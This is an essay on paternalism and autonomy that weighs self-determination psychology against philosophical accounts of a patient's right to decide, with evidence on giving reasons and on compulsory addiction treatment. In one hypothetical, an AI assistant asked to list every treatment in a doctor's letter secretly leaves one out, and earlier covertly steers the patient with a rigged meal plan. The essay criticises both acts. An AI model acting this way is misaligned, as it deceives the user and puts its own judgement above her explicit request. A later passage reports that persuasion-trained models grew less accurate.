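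Conly thinks that only a cost-benefit analysis can separate acceptable from unacceptable paternalism. She counts the psychological burden of interference against a policy, so she could accept everything self-determination theorists have found about pressure and still support a ban on cigarettes if it saved enough lives.

Conly compares the smoker to a man about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. The comparison is imperfect because the man doesn't want to drink antifreeze, whereas smokers know they are smoking. She replies that people can know the facts without really appreciating the danger, and that most smokers probably wish they didn't smoke. This is a good argument for helping those smokers, but a ban would also stop the ones who understand the risk and are glad to take it.

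Arneson argues against the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought that competent adults have a right to make voluntary choices about their own lives, even harmful ones. They disagree, for example, about a law that requires people to wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. Feinberg defended it without appealing to paternalism. He argued that some walkers would forget the danger, that hunters who shot someone would suffer guilt, and that the public might have to pay the hospital bills. Arneson imagines instead that the walkers know the danger and have insurance, and that the hunters feel no guilt. He still thinks the law is obviously sensible, because it prevents walkers from getting shot.

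In a more extreme case, Tom, a competent young man, wants to kill himself over a disappointment he knows he will get over, such as somebody else adopting the rabbit he wanted. Feinberg's view would forbid others to stop him by force, and Arneson thinks this shows that the view has gone badly wrong. Dworkin suggests a milder measure, a compulsory waiting period before irreversible decisions. He thinks reasonable people would accept this in advance because they know that despair can pass.

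Arneson also objects that a ban on paternalism is unfair, and he calls opposition to paternalism "an ideology of the good choosers". People who choose badly may gain a great deal from paternalism, while people who choose well gain little. Those who choose badly are also often worse off to begin with, through no fault of their own.

This is a strong argument against a ban that rests on average welfare, since the people the ban fails may be those who most need help. But Arneson also recognizes that officials make mistakes and that labeling people as bad choosers stigmatizes them. The 190 patients might feel less capable if they learned why their doctor was pressing them. The doctor could avoid this by hiding the reason, but then he would be deceiving them as well as pressuring them.

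## Autonomy as a psychological need and autonomy as a right to decide

Psychologists who study autonomy support and philosophers who oppose paternalism both defend something they call autonomy. The word began in politics, where it meant a state's right to run its own affairs. English speakers did not apply it to individuals until the nineteenth century, as Darwall notes in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (2006). Autonomy as a right to decide is still close to the political meaning, in which an annexed country loses its autonomy even if its new rulers govern it better.

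The psychological need is more like a need for vitamins, in that the woman with diabetes can get more or less autonomy, and from several sources. If her job and her marriage leave her feeling free, one overbearing doctor may do her little harm. A loss of autonomy can also be worth it if she gains enough health or competence in return. Researchers can measure how well she is doing, and Bradshaw and Ryan mention behavioural and neurological indicators as well as questionnaires.

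Her right to decide about the tablets gives her authority over one particular matter, and a flexible employer can't make up for a doctor who ignores it. She has the right whether or not she feels pressured. No brain scan could show that she has it, because who gets to decide is a moral or legal question. The right covers only her own treatment, and danger to other people may override it. But her doctor doesn't gain the right to decide just because she would be healthier if he did.

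### The daughter and the broccoli

Darwall distinguishes valuing a person's autonomy because it benefits her from recognizing her claim to it. In his example, parents want their daughter to eat broccoli. While she is very young, they can consider only her welfare, and her protests matter mainly as a sign of how unpleasant the meal will be for her. When she comes home in middle age, it is disrespectful for them to keep urging her after she objects.

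By then, making her own choices also matters more to her wellbeing, and loving parents would take that into account. Darwall therefore supposes that they do, and that they still conclude she would be better off eating the broccoli, even after all the nagging. They would almost certainly be wrong. But the objection holds even if they are right, because working out what is best for her, when the choice is hers, already involves "one or two thoughts too many".

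The daughter could argue that she will be happier and healthier if she picks her own food. That gives her parents a reason to back off, but they can weigh it against the vitamins. Or she could tell them to stop. She has the standing to demand this even if she gives them no new information about her welfare, and if they ignore her, they have to answer to her and may owe her an apology. Darwall calls this a "second-personal" reason, because it exists only if one person can address it to another. Self-determination theorists can supply evidence that she will be happier and healthier, but no evidence of that kind gives her the standing to make the demand.

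Darwall also explains why a claim to autonomy does not require people to maximise autonomy. Suppose that the shock of seeing you interfere with one person's choice would stop someone else from interfering with a third person's choice in the same way. One interference will happen whatever you do, so if you cared only about minimising interferences, you would have no reason to hold back. If your example would stop two people, you would have a reason to interfere. In both cases, the first person can still demand that you leave her alone.

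### A refusal that settles the question

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) applies a similar distinction to two patients who need a feeding tube. Bob understands that the operation has small risks and large benefits, and he refuses it. Carl also refuses, but he is confused, does not properly understand the risks and benefits, and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, so someone else has to decide for him.

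The person deciding for Carl should still take his refusal into account, because it affects what is good for him. Forcing an operation on him might traumatize him, and having some say in one's life may be part of a good life even for someone not competent to make medical decisions. If these considerations outweigh the benefits of the tube, Carl's will is what Groll calls "substantially decisive". Bob's will is "structurally decisive", meaning that it settles the question and makes his good irrelevant to what the doctor should do, though she may still try to change his mind.

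Suppose that Bob's doctor treats him as if he were Carl. She weighs his refusal along with everything else that affects his welfare, finds it decisive, and tells him she has decided against the operation because he doesn't want it. Bob might well reply, "It was not your decision to make!" She has done what he wanted because he wanted it, but Groll thinks she has still failed to respect him.

Groll contrasts this kind of authority with expertise. If the woman with diabetes tells her doctor that the tablets never help anyone, he can check this against the evidence, and the stronger the evidence against her, the less weight her word should have. But her refusal to take them is not a claim he can check, and it binds him even if it is a mistake.

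Everything psychologists have learned about the need for autonomy could help the person deciding for Carl. An adviser who cares only about welfare treats every patient like Carl, as someone to decide for, though the adviser usually gives the patient's wishes great weight.

### A stranger in your bed

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives an example of a wrong that makes nobody worse off. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home, naps in your bed and leaves no trace. You never find out, but most people would say that he has wronged you.

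Ripstein argues in *Beyond the Harm Principle* that Mill's principle fails to account for a familiar class of wrongs that most liberals would want to prohibit. He proposes replacing it with a "sovereignty principle", taking the word from Mill's statement that individuals are sovereign over their bodies and minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* describes this as the principle that the law should coerce people only when they wrongfully interfere with the sovereignty of others. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) describes a related criticism. Defenders of Mill's principle often use an idea of personal sovereignty to explain how it applies, and critics reply that sovereignty is then sufficient without any mention of harm.

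An adviser can trespass in a similar way. Suppose the woman with diabetes becomes willing to consider medication, and her doctor sends her a long letter describing four treatments. She gives the letter to the AI assistant and asks it to list every treatment in it. The assistant leaves out a weekly injection because it judges she would do badly on it. She picks the tablets, as she would have from the full list, and never rereads the letter.

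Her blood sugar, her mood and her sense of having chosen freely are the same as they would have been if the assistant had shown her every treatment. When the assistant secretly steered her with a rigged meal plan, it changed her decision, though she still felt free. This time it did not change her decision, so no study of her wellbeing could detect any difference. Yet the assistant decided which treatments she could consider, even though she had asked to see them all.

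The complaint is that the assistant left out the injection because of its own judgement of what was good for her. If she had asked it to skip anything involving needles, the same list of three would have been a good answer. The reason for the omission matters, even though people expect a summary to leave things out and so may find this less serious than the nap.

### Deferring because it works

A doctor can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. Groll imagines that Sabina pays off her friend Ernest's debts for his own good, without considering what he wants. Ernest does want her to pay them, but on Groll's account she still acts paternalistically, because she acts for his good without treating his wishes as settling the matter.

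A doctor who lets patients decide because studies show that they do better that way is more considerate than Sabina, since he pays attention to what they want. But he is in the same position as Bob's doctor. He has weighed the woman's refusal, calculated that accepting it will do the most good, and given her permission. On Darwall's and Groll's accounts, she never needed his permission. New evidence could also end a duty to let patients decide that rests on these studies, but the objection about permission would apply even if the evidence never changed.

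The difference would show if he once pressured a patient and she complained. He could sincerely apologize for misjudging what would help her, but if the pressure had helped, he would see nothing to apologize for. On Darwall's account, she could still complain that he had failed to respect her authority.

A doctor who defers to a patient for the wrong reason has not necessarily violated a right, just as a burglar who stays out of your house only because of the alarm has not trespassed. The doctor's fault may lie entirely in his attitude. If so, the wrong-reason objection is compatible with one version of the convergence claim, that concern for welfare always leads to the same conduct as respect. But on that objection, deferring to the patient for the sake of welfare alone does not amount to respecting the patient.

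Groll suspects that the adviser's attitude matters even where nobody has a clear right. Eleanor, who owns a company, asks her employees whether she should ban trans fats from the cafeteria. They unanimously oppose the ban, without particularly good reasons, and she imposes it anyway for the sake of their health. Groll thinks this is wrong, although Eleanor could have introduced the same ban to save money. Zella introduces the same ban at her own company because her employees petition for it and persuade her that it would be good for them. Groll sees nothing wrong with this, even though Zella, like Eleanor, doesn't think she needs her employees' permission.

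Groll's explanation is that Eleanor acts partly because she thinks her employees are failing to use good judgement they are capable of, whereas Zella doesn't act for that reason. But if Eleanor is right about her employees' judgement, why shouldn't she act on it? Groll calls this a "hard question" and says that answering it would take an account of what is valuable about autonomy. The psychologists' findings might therefore still be part of the answer.

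In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) revisits whether paternalism and rights are systematically connected. According to Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, Groll argues that paternalism towards competent adults always violates a right and is therefore always wrong to some degree. An act that is wrong to some degree can still be justified overall, so this view does not rule out all such paternalism.

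### Whether harmless wrongs matter

A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, can deny that the stranger in the bed did anything wrong if nobody is worse off. The consequentialist can still defend outrage at trespassers as a useful habit, because most trespassers steal, break things or frighten someone, and none can be certain of leaving no trace.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the limits of law describes indirect utilitarianism, a theory that fits this reply. On this theory, an action's effects on happiness determine whether it is right, but people may do better by following firm rules than by calculating those effects. A hospital could therefore train its doctors to treat a competent patient's refusal as final, without asking in each case whether deferring will do good. Groll's account allows for this, because Bob's refusal can settle the matter for his doctor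 even if patients are given this authority because the practice does people good.

This reply answers much of the wrong-reason objection, since a doctor who has learned the rule no longer defers because of a calculation about the particular patient. But the hospital still has the rule because it works. The encyclopedia calls it "a formidable challenge" to derive a principle as strict as Mill's in this way, and notes that the philosopher John Gray wrote a book attempting it and later repudiated the attempt.

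If harmless wrongs don't matter, it is also hard to explain why people are upset when they discover them. Suppose a friend of the woman reads the doctor's letter and points out the missing injection, and the woman is upset. If nothing bad had happened until then, the friend caused the only harm. The woman would more naturally say she is upset about what the assistant did. The consequentialist can answer that the assistant was wrong to risk upsetting her. But then it would have behaved better if it had also deleted the letter so that she could never find out, and most people would think deleting it made matters worse.

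The consequentialist can instead count the intrusion itself as a harm. The encyclopedia mentions the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that some things may be bad for people whether or not they mind them, and that these might include being "deprived of dignity". On this view, the stranger and the assistant both did some harm after all, which brings welfare closer to respect. But scales of mood or vitality would not measure this harm, so the trials and surveys don't support this version of convergence.

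### From the need for autonomy to Kant

Some writers have used self-determination theory to connect the psychological need for autonomy with Kant's moral philosophy. For Kant, an autonomous will is free of appetites and of the desire for happiness, and gives itself the law it follows (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Autonomy and morality*, Arvanitis (2017) drops Kant's metaphysics, in which the will has no connection to the empirical world, and looks for the closest psychological equivalent to Kantian autonomy.

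Arvanitis imagines people who dive in to save a drowning man for different reasons. One wants a reward, and another wants to prove to himself how brave he is. A third believes that every life is valuable. A fourth has also considered the danger to himself and the distress his death would cause his family, and still endorses the principle that he ought to help. Arvanitis treats the fourth person's act as truly moral in Kant's sense, because the principle fits with everything else he values and no outside incentive explains what he does.

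According to Arvanitis, reasons, choice and other things that should help a patient take her tablets willingly should also help people internalize moral norms. Arvanitis also expects people to internalize norms of justice and solidarity especially easily, because societies built on them satisfy people's needs. These were predictions, since researchers in this tradition had not explicitly studied how moral norms develop.

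Curren and Ryan (2020), in *Moral self-determination*, cite experiments in which 20-month-old children very often helped others spontaneously, but helped less often once the experimenters rewarded them for it. They also cite a study of junior high school students in Israel, in which there was less bullying where teachers supported autonomy more. So there is some reason to think that people can come to hold moral norms as their own, and that supportive teaching helps.

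This doesn't tell a doctor what he owes his patients. Suppose he believes nobody should suffer because they refused a good treatment. He has thought hard about this norm and it fits with his other values, so he overrides patients' refusals even when it damages his career. His motivation is as fully integrated as the fourth diver's. Arvanitis could reply that people have trouble internalizing norms that thwart their needs, and quotes Ryan and Deci's view that people who commit malevolent crimes or harm the innocent are not typically acting autonomously. But this doctor means well, and the needs he thwarts are his patients', not his own.

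Curren and Ryan come closer to the idea of a right. They write that ordinary morality revolves partly around "entitlements to self-determination", which people need in order to satisfy their psychological needs, and that rules against coercion and deception protect these entitlements. This is a good reason for a society to have such rules, but it is the same kind of reason that the indirect utilitarian gives. In a note, they also sketch an argument from the need for autonomy to morality:

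1. People need to act on values that they can justify to themselves.
2. What they can justify to themselves coincides with what they can justify to one another.
3. What they can justify to one another is what morality permits.
4. So the need for autonomy brings with it a need to be moral.

The second step is doubtful, because the doctor who overrides refusals can justify this to himself but probably not to the patients. Even if the whole argument works, it shows only that the doctor has a need to be moral. Respecting his patients would then be good for him, which adds another benefit to weigh but doesn't explain why the decision belongs to them.

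Self-determination theory's account of autonomy has also drawn criticism. *Questioning Consilience and Autonomy in Self‐Determination Theory* (2023) argues that the theory's supporters describe autonomy both as something that emerges from biological mechanisms and as a kind of volition with effects of its own, without explaining how volition fits into a mechanistic world. The paper proposes an alternative based on hermeneutic and phenomenological philosophy, which start from meaning and lived experience. In this account, people are agents who take part in everyday practices that leave various possibilities open to them.

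If this criticism is right, it weakens the comparison with Kant, because the theory would not have explained how the diver's own will could move him. The trial results would stand, since they don't depend on any view about free will. The alternative would not establish a right to decide either, because it too is an account of what acting is. But defenders of a right to decide can't ignore the problem altogether. Darwall argues that when people make demands of one another, they presuppose that both sides are free to act on reasons that come only from their authority as rational agents.

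The psychologists' account of internalization may help most with the doctor's motives. He might at first leave decisions to his patients for the wrong reason, because he learned in a training course that it works, but after some years do so because he accepts that the decisions are theirs.

He would also need to care about his patients. Curren and Ryan discuss an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which someone recovering in hospital realizes that his visitor has come purely out of duty rather than friendship. A doctor who scrupulously accepted the woman's refusal but didn't care whether she went blind would lack something similar. Curren and Ryan conclude that moral motivation includes valuing people and their wellbeing as well as responding to moral reasons. On that view, the doctor can hope that she takes the tablets, and he can still care what happens to her if she refuses.

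## Giving reasons as a technique and as a form of respect

A doctor can accept that the woman with diabetes should decide whether to take the tablets and still tell her why he recommends them. Self-determination theorists would advise him to explain because people take up a goal more willingly when they see the point of it, and Kantian philosophers because explaining treats her as someone who can judge for herself. The two groups agree more closely here than anywhere else, but they require different things of an explanation.

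### Dots on a screen

Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, tested whether people would come to value a dull task. Participants searched a computer screen for random dots of light and pressed a key whenever they saw one. The experimenters varied whether they gave a reason for doing it, whether they acknowledged how people might feel about it, and whether they conveyed choice or used pressuring language. Participants then had a free period in which they could carry on or stop.

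*Fostering Personal Meaning and Self-relevance* (Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who received more of these three supports felt more choice, found the task more valuable and kept at it more in the free period.

A minority of the people who had received little support also carried on, but apparently for different reasons. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996), in *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning*, report that in the supportive conditions, people who did more of the task also tended to enjoy it more, feel freer and think it more important. In the controlling conditions these correlations were negative. The researchers inferred from this that people there were driven by introjected motivation, such as guilt, but the negative correlations depend on how a fairly small number of people behaved.

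### What an explanation adds

The supportive participants got sympathy and choice along with the reason, so the experiment's overall result doesn't show what explaining does by itself. Steingut, Patall and Trimble (2017) pooled 23 experiments that compared giving a rationale with giving none. Vansteenkiste and colleagues summarize the results:

| Outcome | Average effect of giving a reason |
|---|---|
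| Feeling autonomous | Medium increase |
| Valuing the task | Medium increase |
| Engagement and performance | Small increase |
| Autonomous motivation | None found |
| Controlled motivation | None found |
| Feeling close to others | None found |
| Feeling competent | Decrease |

The results for autonomy and engagement support the theory, but two others don't fit it well. The theory predicts that people who feel freer will become more autonomously motivated, and on average they didn't. Competence also fell, which may matter more to an adviser who cares only about wellbeing, since competence was the main predictor of psychological health in Ng's model of health care. Perhaps hearing why something matters makes people worry about doing it badly. Only a few experiments measured competence, so the decrease may not replicate.

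The averages also combine good explanations with bad ones. Reasons that appealed to people's own goals improved engagement, performance and autonomous motivation more than controlling reasons did. Reasons helped engagement most when the person giving them acknowledged that the task was unpleasant. They helped more with dull tasks than with interesting ones, so a doctor's reasons may help a patient with a dull routine such as taking a daily tablet.

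### Addressing a person's reason

In *The Right to Lie* (1986), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard interprets Kant's ban on treating people merely as means as excluding any treatment they cannot agree to. Someone who lends money on a false promise of repayment can't agree to what is really happening, because he doesn't know what it is. Someone who hands over money at gunpoint knows what is happening but has no say in it. Korsgaard therefore regards deception and coercion as the most basic ways of wronging people. The alternative is to offer reasons and let the other person decide.

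Onora O'Neill makes a similar argument in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985). She argues that people can genuinely consent to something only if they could also have refused it, and if their refusal could have stopped or changed what happens. In other work, she argues that a consideration can serve as a reason for other people only if they can follow it. A doctor who recites the names of six trials to a frightened patient has mentioned evidence without giving her a reason she can follow.

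Stephen Darwall distinguishes reasons that hold no matter who states them from second-personal reasons, which depend on one person's authority to make demands of another. If a man is standing on your foot, you could give him the first kind of reason by pointing out that you are in pain and he is well placed to relieve it, or the second kind by demanding that he get off. Advice normally offers the first kind. High blood sugar threatens the woman's eyesight whether she hears so from her doctor, her sister or a leaflet. But when she refuses the tablets, she is making a demand, which gives her doctor a reason of the second kind.

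So respectful advice means giving her considerations she can assess and accepting her answer. On this view, an explanation can succeed even if it persuades nobody. If she follows the argument about her eyesight, finds it weaker than her reasons for waiting, and says no, the doctor has done what respect required, even though his explanation has failed as a technique for getting her to internalize his goal.

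### Must the reason be true?

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published an experiment on how little information a reason needs to contain to get people to agree to a request. An experimenter approached people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. Some requests came with no reason, some with a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and some with an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

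| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but had no effect for a large one. People seem to have reacted to the form of an explanation without considering its content when little was at stake, but apparently they do pay attention when more is. The groups were small, with about 15 people hearing each version of the small request, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Taking tablets for decades is a large favour, but a doctor also asks for many small ones, such as one more blood test.

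Self-determination theorists can reply that going along with a request differs from internalizing it. Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe an experiment in which pupils in a physical education class heard only that a new activity, tae bo, was "important for their future". This vague reason motivated them through guilt and anxiety, and they did not come to value the activity for themselves.

The reply deals with empty reasons better than with false ones. Vansteenkiste and colleagues think a rationale works best if it is specific, tells people something new and appeals to goals such as health or personal growth, and if the person giving it is sympathetic. A well-made lie can meet all these conditions, and an invented reason is easier to make specific and surprising. Vansteenkiste and colleagues presumably take honesty for granted, but their proposed mechanism doesn't require it. *Self-Regulating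 Interest* (Sansone, Wiebe and Morgan, 1999) describes an earlier experiment in which people found ways to make a boring task more interesting if they had a reason to put in the effort. The reason was a health benefit that the paper calls "ostensible", which suggests that the effect did not depend on the benefit being real.

Recent work on AI persuasion shows that reasons can seem much better than they are. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models, across 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Further training for persuasiveness increased the models' effect on people's opinions by up to 51 percent, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27 percent, while tailoring the arguments to the individual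 mattered less.

The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with facts and evidence, which looks very much like an appeal to reason. They did not rely on threats or flattery. But the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded people, since a model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of good ones. Either way, a developer who selected models only for how well they changed minds would tend to get models that gave more explanations but worse ones.

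These conversations were about politics, and the researchers measured changes in opinion, not wellbeing or lasting motivation. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether false reasons would help a patient keep taking tablets. It is stronger evidence against judging an adviser by how many reasons he gives or how convincing people find them.

Respect requires the doctor to be honest with the woman and to take reasonable care in checking what he tells her. Even a careful doctor may give a false reason because he relied on a trial that later turns out to be wrong, but he has not tried to bypass her judgement. An adviser who cared only about her welfare would not object to a false reason that reliably helped her and that nobody would discover.

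### Is it the adviser's real reason?

Suppose the doctor tells the woman, truthfully, that the tablets would help protect her eyesight. He doesn't mention that his clinic pays him a bonus for each diabetic patient on medication, or that he would not have raised the subject today without it. The bonus doesn't weaken the point about her eyesight. But she is relying on him to choose which facts to give her, and she can't assess how he chose them.

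Psychologists' advice on giving reasons can conflict with candour. Vansteenkiste and colleagues recommend that teachers explain a lesson in terms of the pupil's own goals. They warn that a teacher who says the curriculum is imposed on her too may leave pupils feeling misunderstood and controlled. Yet this may be the honest answer to a pupil who asks why the class is doing algebra today. A teacher can follow the advice by offering a sound reason that matters to the pupil, but she would mislead him if she presented it as the reason algebra is on the timetable.

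Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe an experiment suggesting that giving both reasons could weaken the effect she wants. Some participants heard that reading about recycling would help them contribute to the community, while others heard that it would also save them money. Those who heard both reasons were less absorbed in the task and performed worse than those who heard only the first.

An adviser interested only in motivation could reasonably decide to leave out any true reason that weakens a better one. For the woman with diabetes, the facts most likely to weaken the case are those against it, such as possible side effects or the chance that diet alone will be enough. The experiment didn't test whether leaving out such facts works, since both of its reasons favoured reading. But the rationales in this research are generally reasons for doing what someone else has proposed, and the woman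 also needs the reasons against a proposal to judge it.

The doctor doesn't have to disclose every motive he has. If he would recommend the tablets even without the bonus, she may learn little about her treatment from hearing about it. A workable rule is that he should disclose whatever would give her good reason to discount his advice. He can then choose the considerations relevant to her decision that she is likely to care about most. This is considerate as well as effective, because a woman who paints for a living may find a careful account of her eyesight more useful than one of her cholesterol.

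### May the answer be no?

Much of the research on giving reasons concerns decisions that someone else has already made. Vansteenkiste and colleagues cite two examples in which the people affected had no veto. In surveys, teenagers accepted their parents' prohibitions more readily if the parents gave sensible reasons for them. In a study at a Canadian telecommunications company, employees who felt that managers had explained a reorganization in a supportive way were more accepting of it 13 months later.

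Explaining can be respectful in these cases as well. A manager may be entitled to reorganize a department but still owes the staff an explanation. A doctor has no such entitlement over a competent patient's body. If he treats her taking the tablets as settled, and explains the reasons to make it easier for her to accept, he is still making a decision that belongs to her, even if he does it politely.

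Self-determination theory's founders recognize this danger. Deci and Ryan (2012), in *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing*, suggest what a practitioner might say to a smoker. The practitioner advises trying to quit, acknowledges that smoking can be a comfort and that stopping is hard, and says that the choice is wholly the patient's, ending with "I would respect whichever option you chose." They add that practitioners should say this only if they mean it, and that advice can otherwise become "a subtle form of control".

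Here the psychologists ask for almost everything the Kantian does, but they judge success differently. Deci and Ryan recommend sincerity partly because tone of voice affects how patients take the words, and they expect patients to make lasting changes once they accept a recommendation as their own. On the Kantian view, the practitioner ought to mean the last sentence even if convincingly faking sincerity would produce the same quit rate.

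Deci and Ryan apply a similar standard to motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which practitioners draw out a patient's own thoughts about changing. Two of its proponents had proposed that it works through "change talk", such as patients listing the advantages of quitting smoking or planning how to do it. Deci and Ryan object that the quality of this talk matters more than the amount, because patients may only be repeating what their families want to hear. A further difficulty arises if the counsellor invites reasons for quitting and passes quickly over reasons for smoking. The patient's reasons are her own, and may all be true and sincerely held, but the counsellor has decided which side the patient argues.

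A patient can also turn down the explanation. Deci and Ryan discuss a suggestion, based on research with rural African American women and experience with Mexican American diabetics, that some patients prefer doctors who simply tell them what to do. They answer that preferences vary widely within any such group, so a doctor should respond to the individual and give firmer recommendations to someone who wants them. Respect allows this too, since the patient can still refuse whatever the doctor recommends. If the woman says, "Spare me the details, what would you do?", a lecture on kidney function would ignore her request.

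### How studies count a refusal

Practitioners in the trials rarely get credit for accepting a refusal. Suppose two clinics each offer tablets to 100 people. The first pressures everyone into starting, and 75 are still taking the tablets a year later. The second explains the choice, and 20 people decide against treatment. Of the 80 who start, 70 are still taking the tablets a year later.

$$\text{first clinic: } \frac{75}{100} = 75\% \qquad \text{second clinic: } \frac{70}{100} = 70\%$$

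The pressuring clinic scores higher because the 20 people who made an informed decision count as failures, along with the 10 who lapsed. Leaving out those 20 would raise the second clinic's figure to 70 out of 80, or 87.5 percent, but it would unfairly favor that clinic by dropping its least willing patients while still counting the first clinic's. Researchers have good reason to count everyone they randomized, since dropping people based on what they decided would make the groups different again.

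This problem is especially clear in the large tobacco trial because participants did not have to want to quit in order to enrol. The trial's abstinence figures do not distinguish a smoker who listened to the counsellor, thought it over and chose to continue from one who tried hard to stop and relapsed. Yet a counsellor can score well on the theory's questionnaire for smokers by leaving open the option of not quitting.

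A health ministry that wants to know how many people stop smoking is right to count this way. To learn whether counsellors respected people's decisions, researchers would have to report informed refusals separately. They would also need to check that those who refused understood the risks and were doing what they wanted. Otherwise, a careless clinic could record its lapsed patients as informed refusals.

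Until researchers do this, the explanations that get the most people to agree will do best in their trials. If an honest account of the tablets persuades 70 patients and a slightly slanted one persuades 75, the slanted one will appear better in a trial of adherence.

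## Crisis, addiction and impaired capacity

The woman with diabetes can refuse the tablets this month and accept them next month, but someone who refuses help in a suicidal crisis may die before he can change his mind. He may also be drunk, psychotic or in despair when he refuses. If caring about people's welfare ever requires overruling them, it should be in cases like this. Courts and clinics have also used locked wards, court orders and cash to put much stronger pressure on such people than a stern tone of voice.

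### Drinkers with two kinds of reason

Ryan, Plant and O'Malley (1995), in *Initial motivations for alcohol treatment*, asked people entering an outpatient alcohol clinic why they had come. Their questionnaire separated internalized motivation, such as wanting to change, from external motivation, such as pressure from other people. They tried it on 109 patients, revised it, and gave it to another 98. Eight weeks later they checked attendance records and asked clinicians how involved each patient had been.

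Patients with high levels of both internalized and external motivation had the best attendance and stayed longest. Those with little internalized motivation did worst, however much outside pressure they were under. So pressure didn't make up for not wanting to change, but it didn't seem to hurt patients who already wanted to.

The second finding is a problem for the relative autonomy score, which subtracts controlled motivation from autonomous motivation. A patient who scores 6 on both gets 0, and a patient who scores 6 on autonomous motivation and 2 on controlled motivation gets 4, yet patients like the first stayed in treatment longer.

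The study was small, and attendance doesn't show that patients became sober or better off. Patients with worse drinking problems also had more internalized motivation, so those with both internalized and external motivation may have been the most desperate. It is also unclear how much pressure the patients were under, because Patrick and Williams describe them as mandated to an eight-week programme, while Ryan, Plant and O'Malley describe their second group as seeking treatment.

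### Compulsory treatment

As of early 2026, 37 American states and the District of Columbia had laws allowing involuntary treatment for addiction, according to MedBound Times' *What Decades of Research Reveal About Involuntary Substance Use Treatment*. Most of those states had added or expanded such laws in the previous ten years.

*The Effectiveness of Compulsory Drug Treatment* (Werb, Kamarulzaman and colleagues, 2015) found only nine studies of what happened to people after compulsory treatment. The review excluded drug courts, which let defendants choose treatment over punishment. Three of the nine studies found no significant benefit, two found that people reoffended more, two had unclear results and no comparison group, and two found some benefit.

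One of the two favourable studies looks weaker on inspection. It followed 406 people in Dallas whom courts had sent to six months of residential treatment, along with 100 other people on probation. Within two years, 21 percent of those who completed the programme had gone to prison or jail, compared with 30 percent of those who dropped out and 23 percent of the comparison group. But people who drop out may have been in more trouble to begin with. For everyone sent to treatment, the rate was

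$$\frac{290 \times 0.21 + 116 \times 0.30}{406} \approx 0.24$$

which is almost the same as for people the courts had not sent.

In a study of 2,095 American veterans, 61 percent of those ordered into treatment by a court were off drugs after one year, compared with 48 percent of volunteers with legal trouble and 44 percent of volunteers without it. After five years that advantage was gone, and the figures were 45, 50 and 46 percent. The mandated veterans had started with less serious problems, which may explain why they did better in the first year.

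Some of these studies mainly tested bad treatment. Compulsory centres in China offered activities such as exercise and "moral and legal education", and Thai centres relied on punishment and physical labour. Among 615 heroin users in one Chinese study, 98 percent relapsed within a year, and the rate was about the same whether or not they had entered voluntarily.

Later reviews are not much more encouraging. According to an article reposted by AARC, an Alberta treatment centre, a 2023 review by a Canadian Society of Addiction Medicine task force found 22 comparisons of involuntary with voluntary treatment. Involuntary treatment did worse in ten, about the same in five and better in seven, mostly because people stayed in treatment longer. Only one comparison showed lower drug use afterwards, and the reduction didn't last. University of Washington (2025) reviewers similarly conclude that the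 gains from court mandates are mostly in compliance.

O'Reilly and Wilkinson (2024), in *Involuntary treatment for alcohol and other drugs*, looked at people committed to treatment without a criminal charge. Voluntary patients did as well as involuntary ones or slightly better. In one study of 120 veterans with alcohol problems, the involuntary patients averaged 117 days of sobriety and the voluntary ones 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

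However, for a man who has already turned down voluntary treatment, the alternative to compulsion is probably no treatment, so a judge deciding his case should not compare him with volunteers. If he did as well under compulsion as volunteers do, compulsion might have helped him a great deal. None of the 42 studies in the Canadian review compared involuntary treatment with no treatment. Involuntary patients also tend to be worse off at the start. *Compulsory care of individuals with severe substance use disorders* reports that in Sweden, where courts order about 1,000 people a year into care, they are younger, more severely addicted and more socially disadvantaged than people who seek treatment.

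Researchers now regard it as unethical to assign people to compulsory treatment at random, but one trial did so in the 1980s. Diana Chapman Walsh and colleagues studied 227 workers whose drinking had put their jobs at risk. Some had to enter hospital, some had to attend Alcoholics Anonymous, and some could choose. Over two years, 23 percent of the hospital group needed further inpatient treatment, compared with 38 percent of those who chose and 63 percent of those sent to Alcoholics Anonymous. The hospital group's results are evidence that overruling people can help them. But workers who had to attend meetings did much worse than those who could choose, which shows that the kind of treatment mattered more than who picked it.

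Compulsion may also be dangerous. People who stop taking opioids lose their tolerance, so a dose they used to survive can kill them. In Ontario, 1 in 71 people had an opioid poisoning within a month of leaving residential treatment, and *Admissions to publicly-funded residential treatment for opioid use disorder* reports a higher rate among those mandated to attend, though they may already have been at greater risk. Cochran, Chindavong and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of civil commitment laws for substance use disorder*, found no overall difference in opioid deaths from 2010 to 2021 between American states with and without commitment laws. This is a weak test, because states differ in many other ways and use these laws very unevenly.

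Very few studies have measured how compulsion affects wellbeing. In *Effectiveness of legally mandated non-custodial drug and alcohol treatment orders*, Campbell, Cowie and colleagues (2026) found 11 studies of drug and alcohol courts, with 4,643 people, but none reported quality of life. Rates of depression were about the same with and without an order. Pooled drug test results also showed no difference, but they came from only ten people.

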